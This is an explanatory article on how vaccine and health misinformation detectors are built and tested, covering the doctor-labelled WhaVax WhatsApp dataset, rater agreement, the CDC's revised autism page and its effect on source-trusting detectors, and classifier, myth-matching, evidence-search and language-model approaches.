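Most of the evidence comes from English tweets about one pandemic. Of the twelve datasets that dos Santos and colleagues list, ten consist of tweets, and the other two mix tweets with news. Only two are described as covering languages other than English, and those languages are all European. Exceptions include the *Multi-label multi-class COVID-19 Arabic Twitter dataset*, which has separate classes for true and false information about vaccines. People in the Brazilian WhatsApp groups wrote "vachina", a pun on the Portuguese words for vaccine and China, 1,487 times. A detector that does well on English tweets may fail to pick up what that word implies.

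Famous myths are probably easier to detect than new ones, particularly for language models. These models learn from a great deal of public web text, and Wikipedia and the Mayo Clinic publish the myths together with their refutations. A model that recognises the DNA claim may be repeating a refutation from its training data, and a day-old rumour may not have one yet. A test limited to listed myths also probably leaves out many others. In the COVID-19 part of VaccineLies, 31 of the 48 claims were not among the original 17 and came from a search for unlisted myths.

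A detector can also score well by relying on particular words in a test set. In TruthSeeker2023, a set of political tweets, Thibault and colleagues found that tweets containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labeled "false". A detector could do well on those tweets by flagging every mention of Pfizer, but it would then also flag a pharmacy's notice of its hours for Pfizer shots.

Doing well on vaccine claims is an even weaker sign that a detector will work on subjects where the evidence is thinner. In nutrition, official advice changes. The US dietary guidelines for 2015–2020 dropped a long-standing limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, so a label based on the old advice could have been wrong a year later. In cancer, there is strong evidence that surgery works for early breast cancer but often little on whether a given supplement interferes with chemotherapy. In politics,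 many statements are partly true. LIAR, a widely used set of politicians' statements, uses the six grades given by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, from "true" to "pants on fire". A detector built only to separate myths from everything else has not been trained or tested on intermediate grades such as "half true".

A good result on a carefully labelled vaccine dataset suggests that the detector can recognise known myths about that vaccine in similar text, and can tell people who believe them from people who reject them. A health department could use such a detector to see which of 17 myths is spreading this week, with somebody checking a sample of the flagged posts. For a new vaccine or platform, the department would need to label some new posts and test the detector again.

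Testers learn more when a detector fails on a well-known false claim. Decades of evidence contradict the claim that vaccines cause autism, and refutations of it are all over the internet. A detector that can't handle that claim is unlikely to do better on an obscure one about diet or cancer, where it has less to go on.

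## Who decides what counts as false?

Reference labels usually come from a few people who read each text and vote on it. Copying the verdict of a fact-checker or a health agency is cheaper. Either method usually labels a famous myth correctly. But people disagree about a surprising number of ordinary messages, and agencies revise their advice because of new evidence or changes in leadership.

### Four doctors and 950 WhatsApp messages

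The Brazilian test set WhaVax is useful for seeing how voting works because dos Santos and colleagues released the individual votes along with the labels. They started with an archive of messages from large public WhatsApp groups, mostly sent between 2020 and 2023. The archive's creators found the groups partly by searching for political keywords, so these groups probably argue about vaccines more than a family chat does.

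The researchers kept only the 84,640 messages containing one of 13 Portuguese words for vaccines and vaccination, including "v4c1n4", a disguised spelling. A message warning about "a picada" (the jab) that used none of the 13 words would have been left out, so the word list shaped the test set before any doctor saw a message.

People often forward messages on WhatsApp, so the researchers also removed near-duplicates. Software turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers dropped any message whose numbers were almost the same as those of an earlier one. This left 80,257 messages. Without this step, copies of one rumour could appear in both the examples used to train a detector and those used to test it, and the detector could score well just by matching the copies.

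Four medical professionals labelled the messages. They had never labelled data for software before, so they practised first. Each labelled 50 random messages, the team refined the guidelines after looking at where the answers differed, and then the four labelled another 50, followed by 300. They then labelled the test set, which is 950 messages chosen at random from the 80,257, or about 1%. A message counts as misinformation if at least three of the four voted that way, and 286 messages (30%) met that threshold.

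### How often the doctors agreed

All four doctors agreed that 442 messages were not misinformation and that 204 were. They disagreed on the other 304, almost a third of the total.

| Doctors who voted "misinformation" | Messages | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 442 | Not misinformation |
| 1 | 138 | Not misinformation |
| 2 | 84 | Not misinformation |
| 3 | 82 | Misinformation |
| 4 | 204 | Misinformation |

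Raw agreement can look better than it is, because people who vote at random also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of doctors who gave the same answer. Four doctors make six pairs. All six pairs agree in a unanimous vote, three in a three-to-one vote, and two in a tie. The average over the 950 messages is 0.825.

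Chance agreement depends on how often the doctors voted each way. About 36% of all their votes were for misinformation. Two people voting at random at that rate would both vote for it 13% of the time and both vote against it 41%, so they would agree about 54% of the time. The observed agreement was 82.5%, so kappa is (0.825 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539), or about 0.62, which matches the 0.621 that dos Santos and colleagues report.

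The doctors' kappa of 0.621 means they covered about 62% of the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Two doctors picked at random would disagree on a randomly chosen message about one time in six. A widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch rates 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, so 0.621 only just qualifies, and Landis and Koch themselves called their cutoffs arbitrary. Kappa had been 0.65 at the end of the practice rounds, so agreement didn't improve with more labelling.

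Kappa also tells you nothing about whether the doctors were right. Four doctors who shared the same mistaken belief would get a perfect 1.

Some of the messages show why agreement is hard. At least three doctors voted "misinformation" on "Who knows if it was some vaccine that went wrong?", which hardly makes a claim. At least three also voted that way on a message stating that China admits its COVID-19 vaccines are not very effective. The head of China's disease control agency had said roughly that at a conference in April 2021, although he later complained that people had misread him. The doctors were presumably judging the impression the message leaves, as one might with the accurate headline about COVID deaths among the vaccinated. But a rant about "genocidal vaccines" that urged readers to hunt down politicians did not get three votes, perhaps because the doctors saw it as incitement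 and not as a medical claim. Four other doctors, or the same four with slightly different guidelines, could have decided any of these cases differently.

### What split votes do to a detector's score

The same doctors' opinions on the same 950 messages give very different amounts of misinformation depending on the voting rule. If one doctor's vote were enough, 508 messages (53%) would be misinformation, compared with 204 (21%) if the vote had to be unanimous.

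The clearest problem is the 84 messages on which the four doctors split two to two. Dos Santos and colleagues labelled these ties "not misinformation", which they describe as the conservative choice. A detector that flagged every tie and matched the reference label on every other message would be marked wrong 84 times, even though two doctors agreed with it each time. Its precision would fall from 1.00 to 0.77 (286 out of 370), and its F1 from 1.00 to 0.87.

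It is fairer to compare detectors with the doctors themselves, scored in the same way. The four doctors flagged an average of 342 messages each, of which about 266 ended up with the misinformation label, giving a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.85. These scores are slightly inflated because each doctor's own vote helped to set the labels. A detector with an F1 around 0.85 therefore agrees with the panel about as well as a typical member does, and the best detectors tested on WhaVax scored lower. An F1 of 0.97 would be a bit suspicious, because the detector might have learned the habits of these four people, including their mistakes.

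Keeping every vote and reporting results for unanimous and disputed messages separately seems better than scoring detectors only on the 646 unanimous messages. Dropping the disputed messages would probably raise scores, but only by removing the hard cases, which moderators need the most help with. The released WhaVax file makes separate reporting possible. Most test sets publish only the final label, so their users can't tell whether a detector made an error or the labellers disagreed about the message.

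### The CDC changes its answer

Copying labels from a health agency avoids this voting, and it long seemed safer too. Until November 19, 2025, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism denied any link between the two and added that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, quotes this older wording in *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

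The new text of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* opens by claiming that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

The CDC's website still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Louisiana Republican and a doctor. KFF Health News reported that he cast the deciding committee vote to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after securing a promise that the CDC would not remove such statements from its website.

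The health department cites the Data Quality Act as its reason, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It argues that reviewers have never found studies showing that the vaccines given in the first year of life don't cause autism, so the CDC broke the law by saying they don't. It also says officials spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

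A careful writer could fairly object to "vaccines do not cause autism" as a verdict on each vaccine separately. Most of the famous studies looked at MMR. For the combined shot against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP), a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link with autism, and a government-funded update in 2021 identified no new studies.

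But "inadequate" in such a review means that there are few good studies, not that the vaccine is dangerous. The only DTaP study the 2012 reviewers found did show an association, but it used reports sent to a monitoring system and had no unvaccinated group for comparison. The CDC also cites a large Danish study of aluminum, an ingredient of DTaP and several other infant vaccines, which found no increased risk of developmental disorders. The CDC contrasts this with a result in the study's supplementary material, a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born from 2007 to 2018. If you test enough conditions in enough subgroups, a few results like that will turn up by chance.

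On MMR, the CDC weakens its own case in the rewritten page. It reports that the official reviews found, with "a high strength of evidence", that MMR has no association with autism, but objects that the studies were only observational. They were, but so is the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in people. A randomised trial of MMR would mean deliberately leaving thousands of children unprotected against measles, and nobody should run one.

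Scientists objected within a day or so. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm called the change "a tragedy" in Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*. Doctors and public health advocates told CIDRAP that they could no longer trust the agency, and some of the autism researchers who spoke to The Transmitter expected more unreliable statements from "the junta that took over". The most useful reply for anyone who writes labels came from the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines, which pointed out in *What are the facts on autism?* that science can't prove a negative. Even the Danish MMR study could not exclude an increase of 2% in autism diagnoses. A bigger study could exclude smaller increases, but no study can exclude every increase, so no vaccine can ever meet a standard that requires studies to have "ruled out" a link.

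By July 2026 the CDC had revised its autism statement again, and Cassidy said he would support President Trump's nominee to run the agency. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the revised site still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. This revision appears to be the latest.

### What this does to a detector that trusts the CDC

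A website might use a detector that retrieves sources and is set by its developers to prefer cdc.gov. For years that would have been a sensible setting. When a user posts "MMR causes autism", the software finds the passage on the CDC's site that best matches the post, then asks a language model whether the passage supports or contradicts the claim. Before the change, the passage stated that there was no link, and the verdict was "false".

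Retrieval systems usually cut long pages into shorter passages. The passages on this page contradict each other, so the verdict depends on which one the software fetches.

| Passage that the software fetches | Likely verdict on "MMR causes autism" |
|---|---|
| The heading, without its footnote | False |
| The key points at the top | Unproven |
| The sentence on what reviews found about MMR | False |
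| The paragraph on flaws in the MMR studies | Unproven, or possibly true |

The footnote is at the very bottom of the page, so a passage that contains the heading may well not include the footnote. The detector would then get the right answer from a heading that is there only because of a deal with a senator.

Posts that correct the myth fare worse. If a parent writes "Vaccines don't cause autism, get your kids their shots", a detector that follows the new key points would flag the post, because they contradict it almost word for word. Searching the wider site might not have helped much. When the change came out, other CDC pages and pages of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still stated that vaccines are not linked to autism, according to Powers Health's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). The same detector, using the same trusted sources, could therefore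 have given two people opposite verdicts on the same day.

The problem gets into test sets if somebody updates the reference labels from the same page. In a set of 100 posts, for example, 30 might be misinformation, including 12 that blame vaccines for autism, while 8 of the 70 harmless posts deny the link. If somebody relabels all the posts using the most literal reading of the new key points, the 12 become harmless and the 8 become misinformation, which leaves 26 misinformation posts. A detector that matched the old labels perfectly still flags the original 30 posts, but only 18 of those now count as correct. Its precision, recall and F1 fall from 1.00 to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.64, although neither the detector nor the posts have changed. A detector that simply repeats the CDC's page would now have a perfect score.

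Detectors that don't look anything up won't be affected by the CDC's new page for a while, because a language model's training text ends at some date. Later models will have been trained on the new page and a great many articles rejecting it, and it's hard to guess how that mix will affect their answers. Wichita Liberty's *CDC Autism and Vaccines Webpage*, a blog post that credits Anthropic's Claude with research assistance, is a small encouraging example. It concluded that the old wording was accurate and that the new text contradicts decades of research. But that is one person using one chatbot, and the person may have steered it. A proper test would put the same questions to several chatbots, with and without access to the CDC's site, and compare the answers.

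### Two federal lists of vaccines

Some labels depend on what the government recommends, which became hard to state in 2026. Kennedy had replaced all 17 members of the expert panel that advises the CDC on vaccines. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on March 16 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the cut, set aside the new panel's votes and barred 13 of its members from serving. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the government appealed only the part of the ruling about the panel's members. When the appeals court heard the case in October, the panel had not met since the ruling.

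In August, President Trump bypassed the dispute by issuing his own list of recommended childhood vaccines. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the executive order that called for splitting the MMR shot, recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, compared with 18 on the CDC's schedule. It attributes the delay of the administration's earlier plans to litigation. The order doesn't mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed the shots for a rise in cases, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*. The White House didn't tell them what research his claim relied on.

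The sentence "The US government recommends the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn" was true for decades. Then Kennedy's panel voted to downgrade the recommendation, and the judge set that vote aside. The August order lists the vaccine only for high-risk groups and for cases where parents and doctors decide together. A labeller in December 2026 could cite the court ruling to call the sentence true, or the order to call it false.

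An agency decides what it recommends. If the CDC drops a vaccine from its schedule, the claim "the CDC recommends it" becomes false that day, however foolish the decision. But the CDC doesn't decide whether MMR causes autism, and can only report the evidence well or badly. A test set that mixes the two kinds of claim should at least mark which is which, so that an agency's website is used to settle only the first kind.

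The order's advice on MMR makes that line harder to draw. A post reading "Even the White House wants MMR split up, because the combined shot causes autism" describes the policy correctly but gives a false reason for it. A detector that checks the post against official pages will find support for the first half and might not check the second.

### When the early rumour was partly right

Agencies also revise their advice for good reasons. In spring 2021, a detector that followed the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, would have had to change its verdict on AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine twice in four weeks.

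| Date in 2021 | The regulator's position | Label for "AstraZeneca's vaccine can cause blood clots" |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | No indication that the vaccine had caused the reported clots | False |
| March 18 | No overall rise in clots, but a possible link to a very rare kind that comes with low platelet counts | Unsettled |
| April 7 | The rare clots are a possible side effect, to be listed as very rare | True |

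The rumours on social media were often wildly exaggerated, and a post claiming that the vaccine was killing thousands of people was false on all three dates. But somebody who wrote on March 12 that the shot might cause dangerous clots was warning of a real side effect, and any site that deleted the post would have silenced that warning.

Official information about the mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna also changed in late June 2021, when the FDA added a warning about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The CDC had counted about 41 reported cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, and about 2 per million among men of 30 and over. Most patients recovered quickly, and the CDC still judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. A list of vaccine myths drawn up that January could easily have included "the vaccine damages young men's hearts", but by July that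 entry would have needed at least a note about myocarditis.

These revisions followed new evidence. In 2021, doctors reported previously unknown cases, and regulators investigated them, estimated how common they were and published the numbers. The CDC's 2025 autism page, by contrast, cites no new study that found a link between MMR and autism. Nine months after the change, Kennedy's own research effort had still produced no evidence of one, according to Seitz and Armour. Judging a change in an agency's advice therefore requires checking what evidence arrived between the two versions, which a detector that reads only the current page can't do.

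### Better ways to set the labels

One easy protection is to check several authorities and follow the majority. At the end of 2025, a detector that checked the WHO and the American Academy of Pediatrics as well as the CDC would have found the CDC outvoted two to one on vaccines and autism. This works less well in the first weeks of a safety scare, when agencies tend to repeat one another's early statements. It also doesn't work for recommendations, which differ between countries for ordinary reasons. Denmark doesn't give every newborn the hepatitis B vaccine, partly because the disease is rare there, so its policy is a poor guide to what an American baby needs.

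Systematic reviews are harder for a politician to rewrite. Reviewers set out in advance how they will find and grade studies, and anyone can check the result. But reviews are slow, so they can't help with a rumour that is a day old. They can also mislead when quoted selectively. The CDC's new page draws heavily on real reviews, and a detector that translated "insufficient evidence" on DTaP into "may well cause autism" would reach the same conclusion as Kennedy. A document can also look like a review without being checked like one. The health department presents the assessment behind Trump's list as scientific, and it cites many studies. But the department published it directly, apparently without peer review, and both of its authors were prominent skeptics of the COVID-19 vaccine, according to a summary by AMCP (2026), an association of managed care pharmacists.

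Labels could also include their date, source and supporting evidence. Researchers could then judge a post from March 12, 2021 by what anyone could have known that day, and when a source changes, they could find every label that depends on it. The reference site History of Vaccines did this by hand for its article *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* Five days after the CDC's change, the site's editors added a dated note explaining what had happened and updated the article with other authoritative sources. (Their note puts the change on "Wednesday, November 18", but that Wednesday was the 19th, so the dates need checking too.) Dating a label doesn't show which version was right.

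The last option is a third label, "unsettled". It would have been correct for claims about the blood clots on March 18, 2021, and it would suit many of the 84 ties in WhaVax better than "not misinformation" does. Dos Santos and colleagues list one earlier dataset, by Chen, Chu and Subbalakshmi, in which tweets can be "inconclusive". But labellers may use such a label to avoid hard decisions, and campaigners would welcome it. To make parents fear a vaccine, they only need to get the claim that it causes autism moved from "false" to "unsettled", which is roughly what the CDC's new page does.

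One could guard against this by calling a claim unsettled only when good studies still leave room for an effect big enough to matter. The rare clots in March 2021 met that test, because they could kill and nobody yet knew how common they were. A link between MMR and autism does not, because studies rule out an increase of more than about 2%. DTaP is harder to label because few studies have directly tested whether it is linked to autism. Nothing credible points to a link, so "no good evidence for this" would be more accurate than "false" or "unsettled". Labellers would still argue about how big an effect has to be before it matters, though for a vaccine given to millions of children the threshold is probably quite small.

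## How does a detector reach a verdict?

A detector can judge a post such as "measles shots are more dangerous than measles" by comparing it with posts that people have already labelled, looking it up in a list of known myths, searching for evidence, or asking a language model directly. All four methods would probably flag this post, but they work so differently that they make mistakes on different posts.

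### A classifier trained on labelled posts

A classifier starts from a vector, a list of numbers like the ones the Brazilian researchers used to find near-duplicate messages. An embedding model, a language model that puts out numbers instead of words, produces it. The vector for "the jab is worse than the disease" ends up close to the one for the measles post even though the two share few words. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

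p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the vector, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the measles post becomes (0.8, 0.5, −0.2), the weights are 2, 3 and −1, and b is −0.8, then z = 1.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 2.5 and p = 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels the post "misinformation" because p is above the threshold.

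Training sets the weights using labelled examples. For each example, it changes each weight by a small multiple of (y − p) × x, where the label y is 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else. If people correctly label the measles post as misinformation, y − p is 0.08 and the weights barely change. If someone mislabels it as harmless, y − p is −0.92, so the weights change more than ten times as much, in the wrong direction.

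This method, logistic regression, is decades old. Dos Santos and colleagues found that it did as well on the Brazilian WhatsApp messages as much more elaborate models, as long as it started from good vectors. It also takes little computing power to run. Most of the work is in the labelling. Counting the practice rounds, the four doctors made 5,400 judgements to produce 950 labelled messages about one subject in one language.

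Some systems return more than a label. Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on both casual social media posts and more formal texts so that it wouldn't depend on one style of writing. When their system flags a text, it picks the theme that fits best and returns a refutation prepared for that theme. The measles post might therefore get a general reply about vaccine safety that never mentions measles. The researchers tested the system offline, not on a live platform.

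A classifier picks up anything that separates its two sets of training examples, including tone. In the WhatsApp messages, the misinformation had almost three times as many capital letters as the rest and about four times as many emojis. One message, mostly in capitals, accused someone of causing hundreds of thousands of deaths by refusing to buy vaccines. The doctors did not consider it misinformation, but 18 of the 20 models the team tested, including language models, got it wrong.

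Praschk, Fischill-Neudeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that classifiers can also lose accuracy as online language changes, and that fixing this takes costly retraining on recent posts. A classifier built in 2021 was trained on thousands of posts about COVID-19 shots and perhaps none about measles.

### Looking the claim up in a list of myths

Matching also starts with vectors, but it compares the post with a list of known false claims instead of applying learned weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

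cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + ... + aₙ²)

Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. In the made-up vectors below, the first number stands for measles shots, the second for danger and the third for appointments. The individual numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the listed myth |
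|---|---|---|
| Myth on the list: "The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles" | (3, 4, 0) | 1.00 |
| "Measles shots are more dangerous than measles" | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Measles shots are NOT more dangerous than measles, so book yours" | (4, 4, 2) | 0.93 |
| "Measles shots at the clinic this Saturday" | (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 |

For the measles post, the cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. A threshold of 0.8 would correctly exclude the clinic's notice but wrongly include the post that debunks the myth, because that post is about the same claim as the measles post and one "not" hardly changes the vector.

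The software must also check whether a tweet agrees or disagrees with a myth. Hossain and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, because large collections of such sentence pairs already existed. This worked badly in 2020, particularly for tweets that disagreed with a myth.

*Identifying the Adoption or Rejection of Misinformation Targeting COVID-19 Vaccines* (Weinzierl, 2022) infers a tweet's stance by comparing it with tweets whose stance is known. If a new tweet agrees with one that accepts a myth, or disagrees with one that rejects it, then it probably accepts the myth too. Stance is hard to judge from a tweet's words alone. One tweet never says that the vaccine makes pregnancies risky, but it accepts that myth by giving the chance of miscarriage as "Data Unavailable" and advising pregnant women not to take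 the vaccine.

Language models can now compare statements directly. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to decide whether two statements match, with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot. A post debunking a claim then doesn't match that claim, so matching and stance detection become one step.

A myth list needs no labelled posts for each new myth. If a rumour starts that measles shots contain lead, somebody can add the claim to the list and the software can search for it the same day. This calculation also works on a library of published fact-checks. *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system that returns the ten fact-checked claims closest to a post for a person to review.

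Matching posts against a list of known myths misses any rumour that nobody has listed yet. It can also fail on unfamiliar vocabulary. Hossain and colleagues found that general-purpose models didn't treat "Sars-cov-2" as closely related to "coronavirus". After further training on 160 million tweets about COVID-19, the best method ranked the right myth first for 61% of the tweets that repeated one, up from 36%. Rephrasing is another problem, since a search for shared words misses the post about the jab and the disease. Weinzierl and Harabagiu found that word-based search was more accurate than search by meaning, but that combining the two worked best.

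### Searching for evidence

A system that searches for evidence can handle claims that nobody has labelled or listed. It has to find the checkable claim in the post, fetch documents about it, and decide whether they support the claim, refute it or don't provide enough evidence to tell. Some systems, such as the one in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), also have a language model write questions and answer them from the fetched passages before it gives a verdict. For the measles post, the steps might look like this.

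| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the claim | A measles shot is more likely to cause serious harm than a case of measles is |
| Write questions | How often does the shot cause serious harm? How often does measles? |
| Fetch evidence | About 1 in 3,000 to 4,000 children has a seizure from fever after the shot, and nearly all recover fully. Measles kills 1 to 3 of every 1,000 infected children |
| Decide | Refuted |

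In the first step, the system has to choose how to read the post, which could also mean that a child today is more likely to be harmed by the shot than by measles. Whether that is true depends on how much measles is going around, which depends on how many other children have had the shot. If the system picks the wrong reading, it can fetch good evidence and still check a claim the post didn't make.

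Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fact-check 3,000 statements that PolitiFact had already rated, 500 for each of its six grades. The model wrote a Google query, received ten results, and either answered or searched again, for at most three rounds. It saw only titles, links and short extracts, because whole web pages overloaded it. The researchers also removed PolitiFact's pages from the results so that the model couldn't copy the answer.

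Models that could search did better on average than the same models without search, mostly because they were better at recognising true statements. But searching didn't resolve questions of interpretation. When checking a statement that the Obama administration had paid Iran a ransom, the model found the payment but couldn't confirm its purpose, so it answered "half true", whereas PolitiFact had said "mostly false".

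*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) describes a more recent system, BioCheck Agent, which searches only PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers. Given the measles claim, it might search for "measles AND vaccine AND adverse events". Each search returns up to five abstracts, and the system can search up to five times, so it retrieves at most 25. It then writes a report that quotes evidence for and against the claim, summarises that evidence and ends with a verdict.

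Language models sometimes invent papers or quotations, which would make such a report worse than useless. Wang and colleagues check for this mechanically: the paper's PubMed number must be among those that the search returned, and at least 85% of the quoted words must appear in the same order in the abstract. They used the result to train a small model by trial and error, with this score for each report:

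reward = correct verdict (1 or 0) + 0.5 × share of searches using AND or OR + evidence score − share of invented evidence

The evidence score is higher when the report cites several abstracts that clearly bear on the claim. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, evidence quality fell, presumably because the model could be right without good evidence. The full reward raised it and lowered the rate of invented evidence by about 20%.

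A PubMed search can help check an old claim about measles, but it would find nothing about a rumour that a bad vaccine batch put six children in hospital yesterday. A verdict of "not enough information" would then mean only that nobody has published a paper on it. In SciFact, one of the two test sets Wang and colleagues used, the label means only that the documents in the collection don't settle the claim. In HealthFC, the other, it means that no evidence exists anywhere or that the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues left claims with this label out of their main training and tests, so the results don't show how reliably the system withholds a verdict when it should.

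A detector that searches for evidence also needs trustworthy sources, as Quelle and Bovet warn, and the CDC's page on autism shows that even an official source can be unreliable. Irrelevant documents also make verdicts worse. Wang and colleagues tested the search method from *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (2025) with GPT-5.2 on HealthFC, and the model did worse with the retrieved papers than with no search. The method finds papers by comparing vectors, and the researchers suspect that everyday health claims are worded too differently from scientific abstracts for this to work well.

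The main drawback is speed. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, which writes short corrections for health posts on X (formerly Twitter). It searches the web, opens pages, and then writes a note or abstains if the evidence is too weak. It also stores lessons from earlier posts, such as checking the original source and the denominator behind a statistic, as the measles post requires. On one high-end graphics chip, it took 113 seconds per post on average, so it would need about 105 days to get through the 80,257 vaccine messages in the Brazilian WhatsApp archive.

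### Asking a language model directly

The simplest design is the zero-shot prompt. The one in *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance* asks for a "yes" if a tweet contains misinformation and a "no" otherwise. Almost any current model should answer "yes" to the measles post, since its training data will have included refutations of this myth.

This approach requires only access to a model, which generates one short answer per post. Again, the drawback is that a short instruction leaves a lot unspecified. The prompt that dos Santos and colleagues used asks for a 0 or a 1 without defining misinformation. To compensate, the researchers added eight labelled examples, so strictly speaking this wasn't zero-shot prompting. With one of the models, Llama 3.1, they found that even a few examples helped a lot and that more than about eight made little difference.

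Praschk and colleagues asked two 2025 models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each of 3,060 tweets was for, against or neutral about COVID-19 vaccines. The task was to judge each tweet's attitude, not its truth. Both models tended to label neutral tweets as for or against. At its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini labelled 247 of the 1,123 neutral tweets as for the vaccines and 115 as against.

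A second model is a limited safeguard because it can make the same mistakes as the first. Of the 1,981 tweets for which both models returned a summary of their reasoning, both mislabeled 295, and they gave the same wrong label to 262 of those. The summaries were also not much help to a human checker, because OpenAI's system returned none for about a third of the tweets, and some of those it did return didn't fit the label.

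Detectors may struggle with new rumours. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models are easier to mislead about events after their training ends. Quelle and Bovet, however, saw no sudden drop in accuracy after the official end of training for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suggest that OpenAI's later updates had added newer knowledge. Many of the later statements may also have been old claims in new words, which a model can recognise without knowing the news. But a report of a bad vaccine batch in a named town yesterday is new to the model, so it can judge only whether the story sounds plausible.

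### Disguised spellings, irony and pictures

Some posts cause trouble for all four designs. People write "v4c1n4" for "vacina" to get past software that looks for the ordinary word. A word search for "vacina" won't match the disguised form, and a classifier may never have seen it, though a large language model can probably read it much as a person would. The spelling appeared only 14 times in the WhatsApp archive, compared with more than 65,000 uses of "vacina", perhaps because nobody was deleting posts in those encrypted groups. Disguises are probably more common on moderated platforms, and people can invent new ones faster than anyone can add them to a filter. Xiong and colleagues describe the contest as lopsided because changing a post takes almost no effort, while checking one takes a lot.

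Even people can find irony hard to interpret. One tweet studied by Hossain and colleagues said it was a good thing everyone was stocking up on water, because diet soda, cheeseburgers and phone radiation "definitely won't kill us first". One medical school researcher thought it endorsed the myth that drinking water protects against the coronavirus, while another thought it took no position. After discussing the tweet's sarcasm, they agreed that it took no position. Moderators don't have time to discuss each tweet this way.

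In many posts, the claim is in a picture or video. One WhatsApp message urged people to spend an hour watching a "very enlightening" report in which a leading scientist talks about vaccination. The doctors labelled the message harmless because its text makes no false claim, but 17 of the 20 models flagged it. Those flags may have been justified, because nobody can judge the message without watching the video.

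EvoNote turns each image or video into a written caption and then treats it as text. Human judges checked 100 images and 100 videos and found that about 95% of the captions kept the information needed to write a correction. Giving the images and videos directly to a medical model that can process images worked much worse, because the model rarely completed the search and writing steps.

### Where to put the threshold

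The classifier scores below are invented, but the mistakes in them are like the ones that real detectors make.

| Post | Score | Misinformation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Measles shots are more dangerous than measles" | 0.92 | Yes |
| "They let children DIE because they RAN OUT of measles shots!!!" | 0.81 | No |
| "Measles shots gave half my son's class autism" | 0.74 | Yes |
| "People who say measles shots are more dangerous than measles are wrong" | 0.58 | No |
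| "My arm was sore for a week after my measles shot" | 0.44 | No |
| "Funny how healthy kids were before all these shots" | 0.37 | Yes |
| "Measles shots at the clinic this Saturday" | 0.04 | No |

A threshold of 0.9 flags only the first post and misses two pieces of misinformation. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags three harmless posts. No threshold classifies every post correctly, because the angry post about the shortage scores higher than two of the false ones. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the detector makes. Reducing both missed misinformation and false flags at once requires better scores.

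The best threshold depends on the harm M of missing a piece of misinformation and the harm F of wrongly flagging a harmless post. If a post has probability p of being misinformation, leaving it alone has an expected harm of p × M and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, so flagging is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a flag only sends the post to a human reviewer, a miss might be four times as bad as a wrong flag, and the threshold should be 0.2. If a flag deletes the post, a wrong flag might be four times as bad as a miss, and the threshold should be 0.8. This rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the posts that score 0.2 really are misinformation, but many classifiers are poorly calibrated.

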